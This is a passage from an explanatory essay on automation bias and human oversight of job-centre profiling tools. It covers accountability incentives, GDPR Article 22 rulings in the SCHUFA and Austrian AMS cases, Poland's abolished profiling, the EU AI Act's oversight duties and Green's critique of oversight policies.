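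An employment service can't plant a fictional jobseeker in a real interview as easily as a false image can be added to a scanner's display. Practice files would test whether a counsellor notices a contradiction on paper, but not whether she asks the question that would reveal it in an interview. Training that shows staff examples of the tool's failures has the same limitation, though the EDPS reports research suggesting that it, too, can reduce automation bias. Too many examples could make counsellors distrust a tool that is usually right.

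### What officials have to answer for

Supervision can encourage either checking or compliance. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied the first possibility in a simulated-flight experiment published in 2000. Participants who knew they would have to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer automation-bias errors. The researchers could hold participants to account for accuracy because they knew the correct response to every event.

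A counsellor who has to justify only overrides, as in Poland, has an incentive not to check the tool's result, because if she finds an error, she has to justify correcting it. According to the EDPS, some Polish managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

Accountability for accuracy can also be too weak to make a proper check worth a counsellor's time. Suppose the tool is wrong in 20% of cases, a reviewer examines one case in ten, and a counsellor spends an hour dealing with each accepted error the reviewer finds. Accepting a result without checking then takes an average of 1.2 minutes of her time later (0.2 × 0.1 × 60). If she cared only about her own time, she wouldn't spend five minutes on a check, even one that found every error. The reviewer would have to examine about 42% of cases to make the check worthwhile (5 ÷ 12). Most counsellors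 presumably care about their clients as well, but a few random reviews won't give one who doesn't much reason to check.

Albright's explanation suggests that counsellors' willingness to disagree also depends on how supervisors treat mistakes. If a supervisor excuses any mistake that followed the recommendation, a counsellor is accountable only for her overrides, whatever the official policy. But blaming her for every one of the tool's errors that she accepts would be unfair, since she may have had no way to detect them. The EDPS warns against using human overseers as scapegoats in this way. It would be fairer for the supervisor to ask whether she checked the facts available to her, and to ask this equally about acceptances and overrides.

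In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat plan to repeat their earlier Dutch survey experiment with an added accountability condition. They would randomly assign participants to a control group or to "pre-decisional accountability", in which people know before deciding that they will have to account for the decision. They hypothesise that accountability reduces selective adherence to advice that fits a stereotype. The abstract reports no results.

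Such an experiment would need to be very large. In the second Dutch experiment, the gap between the teachers with Moroccan and Dutch names was only 3.7 percentage points. Even if accountability eliminated a gap of that size, the new experiment would need more than 8,000 participants, over ten times as many as in the original analysis, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. Among civil servants the gap went the other way, so there might be little of the expected bias for accountability to reduce.

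### Public offices and experimental tasks

The evidence from public offices and the evidence from experimental tasks mostly concern different remedies.

| Design choice | Who took part | Kind of decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a recommendation to a score | Kentucky judges | Real bail decisions | 30–40% more releases without money in borderline cases |
| Requiring a committee's approval | Swedish counsellors | Real assignments | No recorded moves into job-search assistance against the recommendation |
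| Making the advice optional | Swiss counsellors | Real assignments | No clear effect on their choices |
| Explaining a wrong recommendation | 220 clinicians | Written patient cases | Worse treatment choices when the explanation was limited but easy to understand |
| Warning that a tool discriminates | Hiring and banking professionals | Online choices with small payments | Followed it as readily as a fair tool |
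| Accountability for performance or accuracy | Participants in a laboratory | Simulated flights | Fewer automation-bias errors |

The first three rows show that working rules can strongly affect whether officials follow a tool, but not how to help officials recognise its errors. Most of the evidence on that comes from people who had no jobseeker in front of them and nobody waiting to be seen. The professionals in the online experiment had relevant experience, but they were paid a few euros to choose between people they didn't know.

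## When the law treats advice as a decision

Whether a counsellor really decides also matters in law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts decisions that computers make alone more than decisions that people make with a computer's help. An employment service therefore has a legal reason to call its profiling tool advisory, and courts have had to decide when that description is accurate.

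### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions include those based on profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The EU Court of Justice treats the article as a general prohibition, so an agency can break it even if nobody complains.

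Article 22 makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. A public employment service can seldom use the first two, so it needs either a law that authorises automated decisions or a counsellor whose involvement takes the decision outside Article 22.

In guidelines finalised in February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a decision counts as "solely" automated unless human oversight is meaningful and more than "just a token gesture". They rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which almost any human involvement would be enough, even a counsellor clicking "confirm" on the software's proposed group without looking. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it and should consider all the relevant data.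 If an official routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

Polish counsellors met this test's requirement for authority, because the rules let them change any profile. It is much less clear that they considered all the relevant data, because interviews often lasted four minutes. The guidelines don't specify how often an official may agree with a tool before the agreement counts as routine.

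In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, which Datenschutzbehörde's *DSB Newsletter Nr. 3/2025* (2025) outlines. The draft would reword Article 22, mainly to make automated decisions easier where there is a contract, but would keep the word "solely".

### A score as a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice changed what courts must ask about the human's role. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the banks made the decisions.

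Austria's highest administrative court quotes the Court of Justice's reasoning in the SCHUFA case at length in a judgment about the country's job-centre tool (Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023)). Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person significantly. The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's computers calculated the score without human involvement, which met the second condition. The third was met because banks nearly always refused a loan when the score was too low. A score is therefore an automated decision if the person who acts on it "draws strongly" on it.

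Under the regulators' test, a court asks whether a human took a real part in the final choice. After SCHUFA, it must also ask how much that choice depended on the score. A counsellor might have full authority, interview the jobseeker properly and still give the score so much weight that it determines the outcome.

The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would escape Article 22. A rejected applicant might then never get an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one and the bank wouldn't know how the score worked. This argument is weaker for a job centre, where the same agency usually runs the tool and employs the counsellor, so it could explain both the tool's output and the counsellor's decision.

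The ruling also leaves open how strong the influence must be. The Polish acceptance rate of 99.4% looks a lot like "nearly all cases", but that alone doesn't prove that counsellors depend on the tool. Suppose counsellors accept 95 of 100 recommendations to place someone in a low-support group. If they would have put 90 of those people there without the tool, it changed about five outcomes, but if they would have put only 50 there, it changed about 45. The case for calling the tool the real decision-maker is much stronger in the second situation, although the override rate is the same in both. Researchers could estimate this influence in Switzerland, where a control group of counsellors saw no predictions, but courts rarely have such evidence.

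### The Austrian ban and the first two judgments

The Austrian employment service, the AMS, planned to make its tool compulsory for counsellors from 1 January 2021. On 16 August 2020, the data protection authority prohibited its use from that date unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then.

The authority gave two reasons. The first was that the law described the AMS's general tasks but didn't specifically authorise this kind of profiling, which created new information about people. The second was Article 22. The authority accepted that internal guidelines gave counsellors the final say, but argued that the guidelines didn't legally bind the AMS and that nobody could review whether staff followed them. It also couldn't rule out that counsellors would sometimes rely on the score alone.

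The AMS appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban on 18 December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human involvement. Under the AMS's guidelines, counsellors had to discuss the score with the jobseeker, record any disagreement and then decide for themselves, and the court considered these rules binding on staff.

The authority had warned that counselling sessions were getting shorter and that counsellors might adopt the score routinely. The court replied that it had to decide only whether the processing was lawful, and that whether the AMS prevented misuse was a separate question. On this view, evidence of automation bias, however strong, couldn't have made the tool unlawful under Article 22.

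The data protection authority took the case to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, which waited for the SCHUFA ruling and overturned the first judgment two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. The court agreed with the AMS about the general legal basis. The AMS's statute described its tasks and listed the personal data it could use, and the court thought this was clear enough even though the statute didn't mention the tool. Austrian law sets a stricter standard when officials exercise state power, but the court didn't apply it because it classed job counselling as a service.

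The AMS lost on Article 22. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof pointed out that the bank in the SCHUFA case had also had the final say. Training and guidelines might justify assuming that counsellors wouldn't rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive when they placed someone in a group. The lower court hadn't established how counsellors were supposed to use the score, which other factors they considered, or how heavily they weighed them, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back and told it to hold a hearing.

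It also observed that the employment service's statute clearly contained no provision authorising automated decisions under Article 22. Unless the AMS could find such authority elsewhere, whether the tool was lawful would depend on how strongly counsellors drew on it.

### The 2025 judgment and the missing evidence

On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, quotes parts of the judgment. The court distinguished the tool from SCHUFA's score because counsellors had real authority over the outcome. They were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from the calculated value in each case.

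The AMS had designed several safeguards to support that authority. Counsellors had to interview the jobseeker before every assessment. They could read a detailed explanation of each classification and ask a specialist in their regional office to check a result that looked implausible. If a counsellor corrected a jobseeker's group, the software couldn't overwrite the correction. Jobseekers could complain to an ombudsman. The training covered what the tool left out, such as debts, housing and motivation. It also covered education, which the tool recorded at only three levels, so counsellors had to consider more detailed qualifications themselves.

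The AMS also planned to monitor how often counsellors changed the results. NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), a presentation from a German e-government organisation, lists this monitoring as a safeguard intended to uncover routine acceptance. In Poland, the on-screen warning drew attention to changes. Under the Austrian plan, a counsellor who accepted every result might have had to answer questions, so she would have had less reason to see acceptance as the safe choice.

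These safeguards are better than Poland's, at least on paper, but they mostly show what counsellors should have done. The tool ran only as a pilot, starting at the end of 2018, and the AMS never made it compulsory. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that, according to AMS head Johannes Kopf, the service had to delete everything connected with the tool in autumn 2020, before the court ruled.

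According to PPC Land, the court found "no indications" that counsellors would treat the score as decisive despite their guidelines and the monitoring. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court thought the AMS had taken enough precautions against this. PPC Land's account mentions no override rate from the pilot, no record of interview length and no comparison with counsellors who didn't see the score. Eurofound's summary of the judgment, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), refers only to counsellors' authority and their use of additional information.

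The court had understandable reasons to rely on the rules. The authority had banned the tool before its national launch, so nobody could have observed how counsellors would use it under normal conditions. Banning a tool because staff might disobey the rules is also a serious step. But the Verwaltungsgerichtshof had asked how much weight other factors carried, and Poland's experience shows that rules are not reliable evidence of that.

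The judgment probably stands, although the available sources don't prove that the data protection authority didn't appeal. According to Eurofound, the court did not permit an ordinary appeal, but the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one, for which Austrian law allows six weeks. VOL.AT describes the ban's annulment as final, and the authority's annual report for 2025 discusses other rulings by this court but not this one (Datenschutzbehörde).

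Eurofound also writes that the decision supports continued use of the tool, but the AMS does not plan to use it. Kopf told the Austrian press that too much time had passed and that the deletion had destroyed almost all of an innovation worth about €2.5 million.

A later case shows how hard it may be for an individual to use the SCHUFA test. A man had asked a credit agency to explain the automated decision-making behind his score, a right that depends on Article 22. A mail-order company had looked up the score in 2019, and the lower court thought it was enough that the score could have influenced which payment options the company offered him. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) disagreed on 11 June. It held that the lower court should have established that somebody made a specific decision about him, that the score strongly influenced the decision and that the decision affected him significantly.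 A jobseeker would find strong influence the hardest to establish, because the file looks the same whether or not the counsellor thought about a recommendation before accepting it.

### Why the Polish tool lost in court

In June 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled on profiling in a case brought by the country's human rights commissioner. The Polish constitution allows only a statute to oblige people to disclose information about themselves, and it requires a statute to set out how the authorities collect that information. Parliament had put the three profiles in a statute but left the list of personal data to a ministerial regulation. The Tribunal held that leaving the list to a regulation was unconstitutional. The case did not concern counsellors' behaviour.

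The Verwaltungsgerichtshof accepted the Austrian employment service's statute as a legal basis partly because the statute itself listed the data. In principle, the Polish parliament could have moved its own list into the statute and kept the same questionnaire, scoring and four-minute interviews, but the government abolished profiling instead.

This kind of challenge is much easier to prove than one based on automation bias, since a judge only has to read the statute and the regulation. It also makes governments debate in parliament what they want to know about unemployed people. But a statute can specify the data clearly and still leave a counsellor with no practical chance to disagree with the result.

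### The AI Act and automation bias

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, particularly when the system gives recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

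A service might comply with the Act's awareness requirement by adding a training module or an on-screen notice, but a warning had little effect in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment. The Act doesn't specify what share of a tool's errors overseers must catch. The support requirement could be more useful, because a counsellor with four minutes for an interview can plausibly say she lacks support.

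These duties apply only if profiling is high-risk. One entry on the Act's list of high-risk uses covers recruitment, which mainly concerns employers. Another covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", and the Act's preamble mentions help for people who have lost their jobs. Poland's profile III shut people out of the regular programmes, so it probably fits this second entry. Austria's tool is a harder case because, PPC Land reports, people in the lowest group would have kept access to 90–95% of support measures and lost only expensive specialised training. The AMS could argue that such training isn't an essential service.

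The Act exempts some listed systems that perform preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people. A job-centre profiling tool would therefore stay in the high-risk category even if the service called it advisory or argued that it only prepares a decision for the counsellor.

The tool must also be an AI system, which the Act defines as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. Polish officials and a statistician set the points for each answer, and the software added them up, so the Polish tool would probably not count as AI. The designers used data to adjust the points and cut-offs, which is some reason to count it, but people made those adjustments and the software in the job centres did not learn.

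Sweden's neural network clearly counts as AI, while the Austrian tool is again a borderline case. It used logistic regression, whose coefficients come from data. However, the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI mention logistic regression among established methods in a passage on systems that fall outside the definition. The guidelines aren't binding, and the passage is hard to interpret. Kopf seems not to consider regression AI, since he said that the AMS would probably use AI today "instead of the regression calculations of that time".

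The Polish tool, whose results counsellors almost never changed, would therefore probably fall outside the EU AI Act, the law that explicitly mentions automation bias. A points system may need less technical scrutiny than a neural network, but overriding it takes at least as much time and courage. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't have this gap, because it applies to any kind of automated processing.

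The AI Act improves on Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect. Under Article 86 of the Act, someone significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so a counsellor's involvement wouldn't remove this right.

Employment services still have time to prepare for the high-risk duties. These were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list, and that was still the date in early October 2026. The Act as adopted also gave public authorities until August 2030 to deal with systems they were already using. In a January 2026 letter to Austrian public bodies, the Datenschutzbehörde (2026) noted that they were increasingly turning to AI amid budget cuts. Services that introduce a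 tool to save money may be reluctant to pay for the time that meaningful oversight takes.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such policies can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 documents from around the world: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about American risk-assessment tools, including the one in Allegheny County. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress the official's discretion to depart from the tool, and others require human involvement to be meaningful.

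Green's first objection is that these policies rest on an untested assumption. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people can't reliably do what the rules require, such as noticing when a recommendation is wrong. His second objection, which follows from the first, is that an agency that wants to use a doubtful tool can answer its critics by promising that an official will check every result. The promise makes the tool seem acceptable without correcting its faults, and if something goes wrong, the agency or the vendor can blame the official.

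Green's description partly fits the Austrian litigation. In 2025 the court accepted the tool because counsellors were supposed to correct it, and its reasoning on Article 22 didn't require the AMS to show that they could. But the AMS had gone beyond an empty promise by planning training, explanations and monitoring.

Green would instead require an agency to justify the tool publicly and get approval before using it. The agency should not use a tool that violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, even with a human overseer. The agency would also need evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the tool improves officials' decisions.

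Poland's ministry would have struggled to meet these conditions because its scoring was secret and poorly tested. The AMS might have had to run its pilot with a control group. The Austrian Academy of Sciences, whose researchers studied the tool before the ban, recommended related measures, including public consultation and rights for jobseekers to see their results and object to them.

The best reply to Green is that oversight sometimes works and protects people in ways that prior approval can't. Call workers in Allegheny County investigated many of the cases that a faulty score had rated too low, and a law could try to give other officials the same time and first-hand information. Public reviewers also examine a tool in general, so they can't foresee the jobseeker whose long gap in employment came from caring for his mother. He needs a counsellor who can change his result.

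Oversight rules can also give regulators a reason to intervene. The Austrian authority cited Article 22 as one of its grounds for stopping the tool before its national launch. Green's conditions might have stopped it too, but they would require new laws, and public approval does not guarantee quality. The Polish parliament approved the division into three profiles, including the rule that gave people in profile III so little help.

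Green would still allow human oversight where evidence supports it. The remaining disagreement is about what an agency should do before it has that evidence. Green would have the agency wait. A defender of oversight rules might let it start using the tool with safeguards and learn from the results, partly because a small pilot may not show how counsellors will behave after several years with a full caseload.

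Waiting can also harm jobseekers if counsellors choose badly without a tool, as they seem to have done in Switzerland. The case for waiting is stronger when a wrong result would exclude someone from nearly all help, as a wrong assignment to profile III did.
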